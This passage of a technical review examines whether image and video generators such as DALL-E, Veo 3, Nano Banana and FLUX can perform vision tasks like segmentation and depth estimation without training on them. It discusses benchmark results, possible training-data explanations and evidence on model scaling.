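These averages combine five criteria, including the steadiness of the picture, so they are not success rates and make the models look better at the tasks than they were. The model Kling scored 2.43 for steadiness and 0.01 for following the instruction, so most of its overall score came from stable videos that did not do the task. No model scored above 0.59 for following the instruction.

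Automatic grading is another source of error. *Wan-R1* (2026), a study of video models that solve mazes, describes a vision-language model that gave a perfect score to a video with visible glitches. Such mistakes would raise scores, so they would not explain the low results on MME-CoF. But they are a reason to ignore small differences between models, especially within categories, which have about five items each.

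The two studies disagree more about which standard to apply than about what Veo 3 did. Wiedemer and colleagues ask whether it can ever do a task and how fast such models are improving, while Guo and colleagues ask whether its results are reliable. A model that solves a small maze in one of seven attempts meets the first standard but not the second. Both studies cover models from 2025, so neither shows how well the newest video generators would do.

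### Image generators on standard vision tests

Newer image generators are easier to test than DALL-E because many accept a whole picture along with an instruction. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026) uses such inputs to compare general image generators with specialist models. Its benchmark, PROBEGEN, covers 20 models and uses 500 randomly chosen examples from each of 11 published test sets.

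To test segmentation, they asked a generator to paint a named object white and everything else black. A program then split the result into light and dark pixels and compared the white area with the correct one. The usual measure is intersection over union:

IoU = (area in both masks) / (area in either mask)

A mask that covers a whole cow and an equal area of grass has an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5. Di and colleagues averaged the IoU over the images and multiplied by 100. OpenAI never published this kind of outline comparison for its recolored cats.

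Each generator had one attempt per image and received the same prompts, and the same program processed all the outputs. The scores are therefore much closer to what an ordinary user would get than scores based on the best frame, the best of ten attempts or a different prompt for each model.

| Test | Nano Banana 2 | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation from indirect descriptions (ReasonSeg) | 70.3 | 62.5 |
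| Segmentation of paintings (DRAM) | 82.5 | 75.5 |
| Segmentation of manga (Manga109) | 55.4 | 18.0 |
| Segmentation from direct descriptions (RefCOCO) | 70.4 | 79.4 |
| Average depth error, indoor photographs (NYUv2) | 12.8% | 4.5% |
| Average counting error, in objects | 7.3 | 16.7 |

(Higher is better for segmentation and lower is better for the two errors.)

Nano Banana 2, one of Google's image generators, did best where the images or descriptions were unusual. In the ReasonSeg benchmark, for example, the task might be to find "the source of the dairy we eat" in a picture of a cow. Specialist systems handle such requests by combining SAM 3, which segments objects from short descriptions, with a language model that works out what to look for. Two versions of this pipeline scored 60.7 and 62.5 on the benchmark, while Nano Banana 2 scored 70.3 without a separate language model.

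An 8-point gap on 500 examples is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap depends on which language model the pipeline uses. SAM 3's developers paired it with Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 77.0 on ReasonSeg, higher than Nano Banana 2. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the procedures differed, but it is still premature to conclude that image generators generally understand indirect descriptions better than specialist pipelines.

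The lead on manga is harder to dismiss, since the best specialist scored only 18.0. Specialists trained mostly on photographs may fail to recognize a cow drawn in a few black lines. An image generator has to draw in many styles, which probably helps it recognize objects in them.

Specialist models kept their advantage on ordinary photographs. The best specialist on the RefCOCO benchmark had been trained on it, but SAM 3 with a language model scored 76.1 without that training. In depth estimation, the specialist's error was about a third of Nano Banana 2's. The depth specialist was also much faster, processing 828 images a minute on one graphics processor, compared with 1.5 for an open image generator on the same hardware.

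In the counting test, the generator had to put a red dot on every object of a given kind, and a program counted the dots. The generator beat the specialist, but the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash, which replied with a number, had a lower average error (4.4). The generators made fewer very large mistakes.

### Redrawing the scene

Some generators failed because they generated a new image instead of transforming the input. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-1.5 returned outputs in the right format, but objects had moved or changed shape. In one example, the designs on a set of bottle caps were different. A mask produced this way may show the right object and still score badly, because its pixels no longer match those of the photograph.

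DALL-E had the same weakness, but its two-panel format made it less visible. A mask has to line up with a particular photograph, so PROBEGEN penalizes changes that would have been hard to notice in OpenAI's demonstrations.

Among other generators, ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 made depth maps but no usable masks, and Seedream 5.0 made masks but no usable depth maps. Four open models, including BAGEL and OmniGen2, could do neither and usually returned the input with its colors or contrast changed. These failures count against the idea that learning to generate images automatically makes a model able to do vision tasks on request. A model might understand the scene and lack only the ability to draw the answer in the required form. But the two Seedream models' opposite failures suggest that the details of training matter a great deal.

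Weaker models also depended more on the wording of the prompt. When Di and colleagues asked only for an object to be segmented, GPT-Image-2 scored 24.6 on 100 images. Its score rose to 52.5 when they also asked for the object to be white and the rest black. Nano Banana 2 scored about 77 with either prompt. Image generators therefore do not all share the sensitivity to wording seen in DALL-E and Veo 3.

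### Vision Banana and the effect of instruction tuning

In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026), Gabeur, Long and colleagues at Google trained the image generator Nano Banana Pro to produce vision outputs. They continued its training on its original data, mixed with a small proportion of vision tasks, and called the result Vision Banana. This kind of additional training, which teaches a model to follow particular kinds of request, is called instruction tuning.

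Part of its purpose was to make the outputs exact enough to measure. To report depth in meters, Vision Banana paints each pixel in a color that stands for a distance. The researchers first convert a distance d into a number between 0 and 1:

f(d) = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻²

An object 10 meters away gets 0.75, and one at 4.1 meters gets 0.5. Half the scale therefore covers the first few meters, where precision matters most for a robot grasping objects. The number then determines a position on a path through the possible colors, from black for the nearest objects to white for the most distant. A program can reverse both steps to recover the distance from the color.

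Vision Banana matched or beat specialist models on several tests. On Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, it scored 69.9 for labeling each pixel as road, person, sky and so on, compared with 65.2 for SAM 3. On ReasonSeg it scored 79.3 to SAM 3's 77.0, with Gemini 2.5 Pro interpreting the descriptions for both. In depth estimation on four datasets, 92.9% of its predictions were close to the true distance, compared with 91.8% for the specialist Depth Anything 3. People who compared its ordinary pictures with Nano Banana Pro's liked the two about equally.

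Gabeur and colleagues argue that so little extra training could not have taught the model to see. They think Nano Banana Pro already had the necessary understanding, and the tuning taught it how to present the answers. PROBEGEN partly supports this. Without any tuning, Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 on ReasonSeg and came fairly close to Vision Banana on direct descriptions, so it already had much of its skill at segmentation.

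The case is weaker for 3D tasks. On indoor photographs, Nano Banana Pro had an average depth error of 12.3%, even after Di and colleagues corrected the overall scale of each depth map. Vision Banana's error was 8.1% without that correction. The difference is larger for surface normals, which describe the direction each surface faces. None of the untuned generators in PROBEGEN could draw them reliably, while Vision Banana performed about as well as the specialists. Tuning may have taught Vision Banana only the color code for directions, or it may also have taught the model something about geometry, and these results can't distinguish the two. Even a low proportion of vision data can amount to many examples when the training mixture is large.

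An attempt to reproduce the recipe with an open model was much less successful. In *Open Vision Banana*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to the image generator Qwen-Image-2.1 with about 1.1 million public examples. Their model fell short of Vision Banana on every benchmark. On indoor photographs, the version with the best depth results estimated 49.7% of distances closely, compared with Vision Banana's 94.8%. Its score rose to 92.6% when the researchers corrected the scale of its estimates for each image, so the model had learned the shape of a room but not its size. Google's better results may come from a stronger starting model, better data or a better training procedure. Outsiders cannot tell which because the company did not release the model or its data.

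### Open editing models

With open models, outsiders can run the test that OpenAI made impossible with DALL-E. In *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (May 2026), Liu, Lin and Chen tested three publicly downloadable image editors without tuning them: Qwen-Image-Edit, FireRed-Image-Edit and LongCat-Image-Edit.

The most surprising result was for surface normals, where FireRed's average error on indoor photographs was 17.69 degrees, about the same as Vision Banana's 17.78. Vision Banana was still more accurate on a typical pixel, with a median error of 8.9 degrees compared with FireRed's 11.1. LongCat's average error was 67.9 degrees, and it often drew a stylized picture instead of a map of surface directions.

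A model might use red for "left" when the test uses it for "right", so the researchers corrected for this by trying all 48 ways of assigning and flipping the three directions on five images and keeping the best. Such a small amount of fitting could not produce accurate maps of 654 images from a model that ignored their geometry. The correction may also explain why Di and colleagues found surface normals unsolved when they tested the same version of Qwen-Image-Edit, because without it, a map that is wrong only in its color convention looks entirely wrong.

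On Cityscapes, the best editor scored only 25.7, compared with Vision Banana's 69.9. The editor also had an easier task, because each prompt listed only the kinds of object in the photograph. Some of the errors came from painting the right region in the wrong color.

The two studies also differ sharply on depth. Liu and colleagues measured an average error of 17.6% for Qwen-Image-Edit on indoor photographs, while Di and colleagues measured 5.6% for the same version on a sample from the same dataset. Both corrected the scale of each depth map, but they used different prompts and settings. Since such choices can change the error threefold, none of these numbers should be treated as a fixed property of a model.

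### Whether the tasks were really untrained

Qwen-Image-Edit also shows the main difficulty with zero-shot claims, which is establishing that a model wasn't trained on the task. Liu and colleagues write that their three editors recovered depth "despite receiving no depth supervision". But the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) says that its developers used a specialist model, Depth Pro, as a teacher to supply depth maps during training. Di and colleagues noticed this and treated Qwen's depth scores as those of a model trained on the task.

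This is known only because Qwen's developers described their training. Google, OpenAI and ByteDance have not disclosed what their generators trained on, so outsiders cannot rule out similar training. Di and colleagues therefore use "zero-shot" to mean only that they did not adapt the models and gave them only a prompt and the image. Gabeur and colleagues count Vision Banana's results as zero-shot in the computer vision sense, because it did not train on the benchmarks' own data. But it did train on the same kinds of task, so its results are not zero-shot in the sense that matters for DALL-E.

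Wiedemer and colleagues make the strongest claim, that Veo 3's developers did not explicitly train it for any of the perception tasks except removing noise. The researchers work at the company that built the model, so they are better placed to know than outsiders. Their claim does not rule out incidental examples of the tasks in the training data. Videos on the web include drawing lessons, photo-editing demonstrations and films about special effects, and some presumably show a photograph turning into an outline or losing its background.

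Training on image editing also makes it harder to show that an ability was unanticipated. DALL-E trained only on pictures with captions, so its developers had at least not set it the task of drawing a given cat as a sketch. Modern image editors train on examples of an image, an instruction and the edited result. If Nano Banana 2 turned a photographed cat into a sketch, it would be doing what its developers built it to do. Masks and depth maps are less ordinary requests, but painting everything except one object black is similar to removing a background.

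| Work | What the model received | Known practice | Attempts per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's demonstrations of DALL-E | A caption and the top of a picture | Captioned pictures, with no training in editing | 512 in the published grids |
| Wiedemer and colleagues on Veo 3 | A first frame and an instruction | Removing noise | 10 for most scored tasks |
| Di and colleagues on image generators | A whole picture and an instruction | Image editing, and depth for Qwen | 1 |
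| Liu and colleagues on open editors | A whole picture and an instruction | Image editing, and depth for Qwen | 1 |
| Gabeur and colleagues on Vision Banana | A whole picture and an instruction | The same kinds of vision task | 1 on ReasonSeg |

The later studies measure performance far better than OpenAI did, but mostly on models whose training makes it harder to show that an ability was untrained. Veo 3 is the closest successor to DALL-E in this respect, because it had to perform tasks by continuing a picture. Its scores also depend more than the other models' scores on repeated attempts and carefully chosen prompts. By 2025 researchers were looking for such abilities on purpose, so success was no longer unanticipated in the way OpenAI described.

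Di and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by testing the models on manga and paintings. They reason that developers are unlikely to have trained on many masks of manga characters, so a high score there is better evidence of a general ability. This is a good argument that the models had not memorized the answers, but it does not show that they were never trained to segment images, because a model could have learned from masks of photographs and then applied the skill to drawings.

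An unfamiliar output format is a more direct test, since a model cannot have been trained on a color code that the experimenter has just invented. The existing evidence of this kind is discouraging but inconclusive. Wiedemer and colleagues put a color scale beside a picture and asked Veo 3 to use it to show depth, which it failed to do. The model also struggled to distinguish more than foreground and background, so the problem may have been judging depth rather than using the color scale. A better experiment would start with a task that a generator already does well, such as making an ordinary grayscale depth map, and change only the colors. If the model still succeeded, training on ordinary depth maps would explain less of its success.

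## Training experiments on where the ability comes from

OpenAI trained DALL-E only to generate images from captions, so its ability to redraw a photographed cat must have come from something in its training data. One explanation is that the web contains many images with two related panels. Another is that DALL-E learned copying, drawing and page layout from separate images and combined them when a caption called for all three. OpenAI published no test of either explanation, but other researchers have trained smaller models on different data and compared the results.

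### Paired panels or recombined skills

Some images on the web show two versions of the same subject, such as a shoe in two colors, a yard before and after gardening work, or a photograph beside a sketch. When DALL-E trained on a photograph above a drawing, it had to predict the drawing's tokens from the caption and the photograph. A model that ignored the photograph would have had a higher loss, so training on such images rewarded image transformation. DALL-E later performed the same calculation when prompted to redraw the cat as a sketch.

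DALL-E's image tokens probably helped. Ramesh and colleagues note that models trained on raw pixels tend to mostly capture relationships between nearby pixels. They compressed the images into tokens partly so that the transformer would use more of its capacity for larger structures, which would include the relationship between two panels.

Even if such images were rare, DALL-E's training set could have contained many of them. If one picture in 10,000 had related panels, the 250 million training pairs would have included 25,000 of them. Some useful examples might not look like panels. For instance, a photograph of a swan on a still lake shows the bird above its upside-down reflection.

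Under the rival explanation, DALL-E could do the task without having seen any such pairs, by combining separate skills much as it combined avocados with armchairs. It could have learned to repeat an object from pictures of matching chairs, to sketch cats from drawings of cats, and to arrange a page from captions that mention a top and a bottom.

If DALL-E learned the ability from paired panels in its training data, retraining it without them should largely eliminate the ability, and transformations that are common on the web should work best. If it recombined separate skills, the ability should survive that retraining, and unusual transformations should work whenever DALL-E is good at each component. Both explanations could also be partly right, if DALL-E learned the format from a few panels and learned what cats and sketches look like from ordinary pictures.

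### Accidental translation lessons

Researchers have run this kind of test on language models. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou, Cherry and Foster examined PaLM, a Google language model that could translate although its developers had not deliberately given it translation examples. They searched its training text and found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs, covering at least 44 languages. In small-scale experiments, they also trained models without the bilingual text, and these models translated substantially worse, although the effect was weaker in larger models.

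PaLM's translation ability therefore came partly from examples that nobody had deliberately included in its training data. The same could be true of DALL-E's image transformations, but nobody has published a count of the paired panels in its training data or retrained it without them. The effect was also weaker in larger PaLM models, which evidently got more of their ability from other text, so the rival explanation remains possible.

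### Training on figures from research papers

The closest experiment with images varied the training data but kept the network's design the same. In *Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting* (2022), Bar, Gandelsman and colleagues collected 88,645 figures from computer vision papers. Many of the figures are grids that show photographs beside processed versions, such as outlines or segmentation masks. They trained models to fill in hidden patches in random crops of the figures, without labels or captions. They also trained the same kinds of model on ImageNet, which consists mostly of single photographs.

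The test was a one-shot task on a two-by-two grid of images. The top row showed a photograph and its segmentation mask, the bottom left showed a new photograph, and the model had to fill in the bottom right. The scores below are the average overlap with the correct mask (IoU, out of 100) across the four parts of the test.

| Method | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on figures |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in all the hidden patches together (MAE-VQGAN) | 5.3 | 27.2 |
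| Generating line by line (VQGAN) | 9.1 | 14.9 |
| Copying the example's mask, with no model | 14.9 | 14.9 |

MAE-VQGAN scored five times as high when trained on the figures as when trained on ImageNet, although ImageNet had about 14 times as many images. This is good evidence that a model can learn to transform images from related panels without anyone defining the tasks. Training on both datasets improved the results further, so ordinary photographs also helped.

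The line-by-line model, which is more like DALL-E, did no better than copying the example's mask. Bar and colleagues suspect that generating in order was the problem. Their grid puts the new photograph beside the gap, whereas OpenAI put it above, where the model could use all of it before filling the gap. The low score therefore does not rule out that a model like DALL-E could learn from panels.

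Research figures also contain many black-and-white masks, while ImageNet contains few, so the ImageNet models may have failed partly because they had not learned to draw masks. The researchers could have separated this effect from the effect of having several panels by cutting the figures into single panels and training a model on those. If that model still did well, the ability would not depend on training on panels side by side.

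The best model was far from reliable. Two systems trained specifically for segmentation, which used higher-resolution images and thousands of labeled examples, scored between 51 and 72 on the same test. Bar and colleagues write that they "do not have a good answer" to why their simple method worked as well as it did.

### Adding captions

DALL-E received a caption describing the task, while Bar and colleagues' models had to infer the task from an example. In *IMProv*, Xu, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) added captions to a model similar to Bar's. They trained it on a mixture of captioned research figures and LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

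Given a photograph and text describing the two panels, but no example, the model scored about 18 on segmentation, only slightly better than the 15 that Bar and colleagues got by copying an unrelated mask. With an example and no text, it scored between 27 and 39, depending on how closely the example resembled the new photograph. The best combination of text and example scored 43. Text helped most when the example showed a different kind of object, where it raised the score from 27 to 36.

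In this model, a caption helped clarify an example but did little by itself. OpenAI's demonstrations used only a caption, which seems to have been the harder setting.

The experiment also helps separate the effect of panels from that of ordinary pictures. A version trained only on captioned figures scored 26.1 when given text and an unrelated example. Adding the ordinary captioned pictures in LAION-400M raised this to 36.3. Replacing the figures with a collection more than three times as large added less than 2 points. Once the model had trained on some panels, ordinary pictures therefore helped more than additional panels, which fits the mixed explanation that the model learns the format from panels and most of its visual knowledge from other images.

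Xu and colleagues trained on far more panels than DALL-E is likely to have had. Half of every training batch came from research figures, or about 154 million crops over the whole run. If one in 10,000 of DALL-E's pictures had related panels, it would have trained on such pictures about 44,000 times. The experiment does not show whether panels are common enough on the web to produce the ability.

There is some reason to doubt that training on captioned web images is enough, at least for technical tasks. The researchers gave the same prompts to two versions of Stable Diffusion, which had been trained on such images, and neither produced a usable black-and-white mask. Xu and colleagues note that captions in standard datasets rarely describe a vision task. Captions about a photo and a sketch are presumably more common, so this failure is weaker evidence about OpenAI's example of a cat redrawn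 as a sketch.

### Tidy pairs and untidy figures

If pairs are useful, one might expect a dataset of carefully matched pairs to work best. Xu and colleagues tried this with about 310,000 pairs of original and edited images. On eight tasks they had held out, a model trained only on these pairs had an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.53 for their model trained on figures and web images. Training on all of this data reduced the error to 0.47. (The error measures how different two images look to a neural network.)

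*Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (Halady, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a broader test that found a similar weakness in models trained on neatly arranged tasks. It compared six models on 106 combinations of task and dataset, including medical scans and underwater photographs, with one worked example in each prompt.

Most of the models used the example to choose among tasks from their training. One model, Painter, had been trained both to remove noise and to brighten dark photographs. When the prompt showed noise removal on dark medical scans, Painter often brightened the scan instead. Four of the six models still used the segmentation colors from their training when the example showed different ones.

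Bar and colleagues' model was one of the two that followed the example's colors, and the only one that usually did better at flipping an image horizontally than simply copying the example's output would. No model could rotate an image by 90 degrees. Halady and colleagues think training on untidy figures forced Bar's model to work out which parts of a picture corresponded, whereas models trained on regular grids could take a shortcut. This is plausible, but the models also differed in size, design and training data, so the test cannot isolate the cause.

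If the explanation is right, DALL-E may have benefited from the disorder of web images. Its training images had no standard layout or fixed set of tasks, so it would have had to infer how panels were related from the captions and the images.

The other exception, SD-VICL, complicates the case for paired panels. It uses Stable Diffusion without further training, but changes the model's attention calculation to match parts of the new image with parts of the example. It ranked first overall. Stable Diffusion had evidently learned much of what it needed from ordinary image training, and SD-VICL's designers manually added the matching step it lacked.

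### Video and separately learned skills

Video is another source of related images, because neighboring frames show the same things with small changes. *VINCIE* (2025) describes an image editor that was trained only on video and outperformed existing systems at making a series of edits. The paired-panel hypothesis may therefore be too narrow. Any data that shows a subject more than once might be enough for a model to learn to preserve that subject while changing something else.

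*Images in Sentences* (2026) supports both explanations. Its developers taught a model to edit images from text instructions and, separately, to follow instructions with pictures inserted among the words. The model could then make edits described by a mixture of words and pictures, which neither kind of training had covered. But examples of things changing also helped. When the developers left video out of the training data, the model could keep objects consistent and place them correctly, but had trouble changing their attributes. Both skills were already close to the final task, so combining them was a smaller step than going from captioned pictures to image editing.

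### Puzzles with missing rules

Researchers can control training data much more tightly with artificial puzzles. *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models* reports an experiment with puzzles similar to Raven's matrices. Each puzzle had three rows that followed one of 40 rules, such as keeping the shape constant or increasing the number of objects by one. The researchers left five rules out of training. They represented the objects as numbers instead of images, so a model could not fail because it drew poorly.

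After training on 4,000 puzzles per rule, the best autoregressive model correctly completed 62.4% of new puzzles across both trained and untrained rules. A diffusion model completed 45.2%. With only 400 examples per rule, both kinds of model largely failed. If the same is true of image transformations, DALL-E might have needed thousands of examples of each kind, although a model with broad training could plausibly learn from fewer.

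The results for the missing rules suggest that the models do not easily recombine the relations and attributes they have learned. The models had trained on the same relations applied to other attributes. Even so, the diffusion models never generated a complete puzzle that followed a missing rule, though they sometimes produced a single correct row. They completed puzzles with missing rules at least as well as the autoregressive models, despite doing worse overall.

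Yet these models clearly recombined familiar parts in new ways. In 800,000 puzzles generated by one diffusion model, about a third of the panels were exact copies from the training set, but none of the rows were. An autoregressive model of the kind that did best at completing puzzles copied 14.9% of its rows.

A model can therefore build new examples of a rule it has practiced without being able to apply a new rule. For DALL-E, sketching an unfamiliar cat may be like using a practiced rule, while performing a transformation that never appeared in its training data may be like applying a new one. The comparison is loose because the puzzle models were trained only on puzzles, without captions.

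### When combinations appear during training

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied recombination more directly in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. They trained diffusion models on simple images labeled with a shape, a color and a size, leaving out some combinations, and then tested whether the models could generate the missing ones. The models learned to generate many of them, but took much longer when the concepts involved were rare in the training data.

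Success on a new combination often rose suddenly, because it required the model to get every component right. If the components are independent, their success rates multiply:

P(combination) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

If a task has three independent components and a model succeeds at each 50% of the time, it completes the whole task 12.5% of the time. At 90% each, it completes the task 73% of the time. For the cat, the components might be preserving the animal, drawing in pencil and placing the drawing in the lower panel. Steady progress on each could make the complete transformation seem to appear suddenly, which would help explain why OpenAI did not anticipate it.

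Bar and colleagues' model shows a similar pattern on some tests with colored shapes. It scored 40 for changing a color and 47 for changing a shape, but only 20 for changing both. But changing shape and size together was no harder than changing size alone, so multiplying the scores for single changes does not predict the score for every combination.

These experiments show that a model can recombine what it has learned without seeing examples of the finished combination, but they do not show that DALL-E did so. A blue triangle is also much simpler than a sketch of a particular cat, which requires the model to find the relevant details elsewhere in the picture.

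### How often a concept appears

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect of frequency in real web data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, they counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in five collections of captioned images. They compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, including both image classifiers and image generators. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

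performance ≈ a + b · log₁₀(frequency)

Under this formula, increasing the number of training examples of a concept from 100 to 1,000 improves performance about as much as increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000. Rare concepts therefore remain difficult for models even when the dataset is very large, and much of what researchers call zero-shot ability depends on the model having seen the concept many times in training.

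If the same pattern holds for relationships between panels, DALL-E should have been better at common transformations than at rare ones. But Udandarao and colleagues counted concepts such as kinds of animal and object, not pairs of panels. A dataset with millions of cats and millions of sketches may have few images that show a cat beside a sketch of the same cat. OpenAI published no success rates for individual transformations, so nobody can compare DALL-E's success at each one with how often it appears on the web.

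### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

A model may acquire an ability before anyone finds a prompt that brings it out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, again with diffusion models trained on simple shapes. At some points in training, the models failed to produce a missing combination from an ordinary prompt, but succeeded when the researchers adjusted the model's internal representation of the prompt. Ordinary prompts began to work only later.

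Results in the puzzle experiment also depended on the sampling method. The diffusion model completed 26.1% of the puzzles with a common method of filling in missing panels, and 45.2% with a more exact method and no change to the model. Failure with a particular prompt or a poor sampling method is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found something similar in FLUX, a diffusion model released that year. In *In-Context LoRA for Diffusion Transformers*, they proposed that image generators can already make sets of related pictures. When they asked FLUX for several panels in one image, it could keep a person, style or typeface fairly consistent across them. Further training on only 20 to 100 sets of images per task improved the results. The small number suggests that much of the ability was already there, but the researchers showed only example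 images and gave no scores.

The method was less consistent when a user supplied one of the panels. When FLUX generated all the panels together, it could adjust each to fit the others, but it could not adjust a supplied photograph. DALL-E had the same constraint, so drawing two matching cats is easier than matching a given cat and does not prove that a model can do the latter.

The 2024 study by Shin, Choi and colleagues that introduced diptych prompting comes closest to repeating OpenAI's experiment. In one prompt, the researchers asked FLUX to "replicate this cat exactly" in a new setting. FLUX at first copied too much of the photograph in the left panel, including the pose and background, so they removed the background. They also compared diptych prompting with a system that feeds reference pictures to FLUX through a specially trained module. People thought diptych prompting preserved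 the subject better in 69.8% of cases and worse in 18.2%.

In *Flux Already Knows*, Kang, Fotiadis and colleagues (2025) simplified the method by putting the same reference picture in eight cells of a three-by-three grid and having FLUX fill in the ninth, without adding a module or training the model further. Repeating the picture helped FLUX preserve the subject. The results support the idea that the model could already relate panels and that a suitable layout elicited this ability.

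Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Edit*, measured how much prompt wording alone could achieve in image editing. They used a version of FLUX designed to fill in missing regions, and gave it a photograph on the left and a blank panel on the right. The model had one attempt per image, and GPT-4o judged whether each edit succeeded.

| Setup | Score from GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Direct editing instruction | 0.14 |
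| Description of two side-by-side images | 0.24 |
| The same description, after training on about 50,000 edits | 0.68 |

Describing the result as a pair of pictures raised FLUX's score by 70%, so the model could do more than its score with the direct instruction suggested. But most edits still failed, and training on examples raised the score far more than rewording did. Zhang and colleagues see the training as a way to build on an ability FLUX already had. It may also have taught FLUX new skills, and the scores don't distinguish between these effects.

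These results do not show how FLUX learned to relate panels, because its developers have not published its training data. It may have trained on many paired images, including ones made by other AI systems. Three versions of Stable Diffusion failed to produce an accurate pair from the diptych prompt that worked on FLUX. If their training data also included web images with related panels, as seems likely, those images were not enough by themselves. FLUX is larger and follows long descriptions better, and either difference could have helped it benefit from such images.

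## What changes with model size

Training data and model size are both possible explanations for DALL-E's image transformations. To test the effect of size, OpenAI would have needed to give the same captions and photographs to several versions of the model that differed only in size, then compare their success rates. It published transformations only from the 12-billion-parameter model, so the evidence supports calling the ability unanticipated but doesn't show whether it depended on scale.

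OpenAI had smaller models, including preliminary versions with up to 1.2 billion parameters. Ramesh and colleagues also mention one with 2.8 billion, but only in a plot about the numerical stability of training. If the 1.2-billion-parameter model had managed to sketch the cat, OpenAI would have known that the ability did not require 12 billion parameters. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because the final model also trained on about 75 times as many image-caption pairs, so either size or data could have been responsible.

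### How loss falls as models grow

OpenAI had already studied size in models that generate images from text. In October 2020, three months before the announcement of DALL-E, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, reported on ten such models with between about 98,000 and 679 million parameters. The models produced 32×32-pixel images, one color value at a time. Their loss followed a smooth curve:

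L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

L is the average penalty per token and N is the number of parameters. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect model because images are partly unpredictable. The other term is the reducible loss, the part that a larger model can remove. N₀ and α are constants fitted to the results, and α determines how quickly the reducible loss shrinks. For the image tokens, the researchers found

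L(N) = 2.0 + (5,100/N)^0.16

with the loss in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. The formula gives 2.62 for the smallest model and 2.15 for the largest, compared with about 5.55 for blind guessing among 256 color values. Making a model ten times larger cuts the reducible loss by 31%, and halving it takes about 76 times as many parameters.

Some abilities may not improve as smoothly as the average loss, because an ability can have only a tiny effect on it. Henighan and colleagues compared the image loss with the real caption and with a blank one. In their largest models, the real caption lowered the loss by about 8 nats per image. Spread over 3,072 image tokens, the caption's entire effect was roughly 0.1% of the loss. Pictures with two related panels are presumably a small part of the training data, so learning to relate the panels could have changed the average loss even less.

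The gain from captions grew roughly with the logarithm of model size, without a visible jump. OpenAI could have measured the benefit of a photograph in the same way, by comparing the loss on a real sketch with and without the matching photograph above it. Repeating this comparison at several model sizes would have shown whether the benefit grew gradually or appeared suddenly.

In another experiment, Henighan and colleagues had models of different sizes complete the lower halves of images, a task close to DALL-E's two-panel setup. Larger models produced more photorealistic completions. Like Image GPT, however, these models received no captions.

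The researchers also saw distinct stages of learning in language models whose loss improved smoothly. They asked models from the GPT-3 family to name the first and second presidents of the United States. Tiny models gave no significant probability to the right answers. Larger models favored George Washington for both, and only models that were larger still answered both correctly.

Aditya Ramesh, who led the work on DALL-E, had advised on the text-and-image experiments. The DALL-E team therefore had access to evidence that loss was predictable, but the image transformations still surprised them. A loss curve can be used to estimate how well a larger model will predict tokens, but not what new things people will be able to do with it.

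Later image generators show similar curves. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) reports smooth trends in the loss and the share of incorrectly predicted tokens across 12 models with 18 million to 2 billion parameters. Ten times as much computation reduced the share of incorrect tokens by only about 2.5%.

### Parti at four sizes

Google's Parti allows a better comparison of what people can see in the images across model sizes. Like DALL-E, it generates an image as a sequence of tokens. Google trained four sizes of the model on the same mixture of data and scored them on MS-COCO captions with FID, where lower is better.

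| Parameters | FID |
|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 |
| 750 million | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 8.10 |
| 20 billion | 7.23 |

*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* describes a "significant quality jump" between 750 million and 3 billion parameters, but the FID scores do not show one. FID improved most with the smallest increase in model size, and improved less with each later increase.

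The differences were clearer on difficult prompts. On Parti's own prompts, people judged the 20-billion-parameter model's image a better match for the text than the 3-billion-parameter model's in 62.7% of comparisons. The larger model's advantage was especially clear for writing and symbols, while the two were about equal on fruit, vegetables and plants. In the published examples, only the 20-billion-parameter model drew a recognizable Porsche 356. The 3-billion-parameter model drew a clean-looking car that never existed, apparently a blend of several 1960s sports cars. The larger model also wrote "Very Deep Learning" correctly on a sign, but the smaller one did not.

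The Parti results are good evidence that size helps with rendering text, although size may not have been the only difference between the models. The researchers had pretrained the largest model's text encoder after finding that this slightly helped a 3-billion-parameter model. They show examples of written signs but do not report a success rate for each size, so readers cannot tell whether the ability appeared suddenly. They also did not test Parti on transforming a supplied photograph.

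Parti's results also show that image models can improve without more parameters. The researchers list DALL-E's FID (lower is better) as about 28, twice that of the smallest Parti model, which had about one thirty-fourth as many parameters. Parti had more training data, a better image tokenizer and a sampling method that strengthens the influence of the caption. The size at which an ability first appears may therefore depend more on how developers trained the models than on the ability itself.

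### Abilities that smaller models lack

The wider debate about scale has mostly concerned language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses "emergent" in the scale-dependent sense, for abilities at which models perform close to guessing up to some size and then well above it. The paper concludes that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

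GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, including three-digit addition and subtraction, until they reached 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google language model, needed 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance with one example in the prompt. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be responsible, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major design changes they had proposed. A model's failure at a task can therefore be a poor guide to what a larger model of similar design will do.

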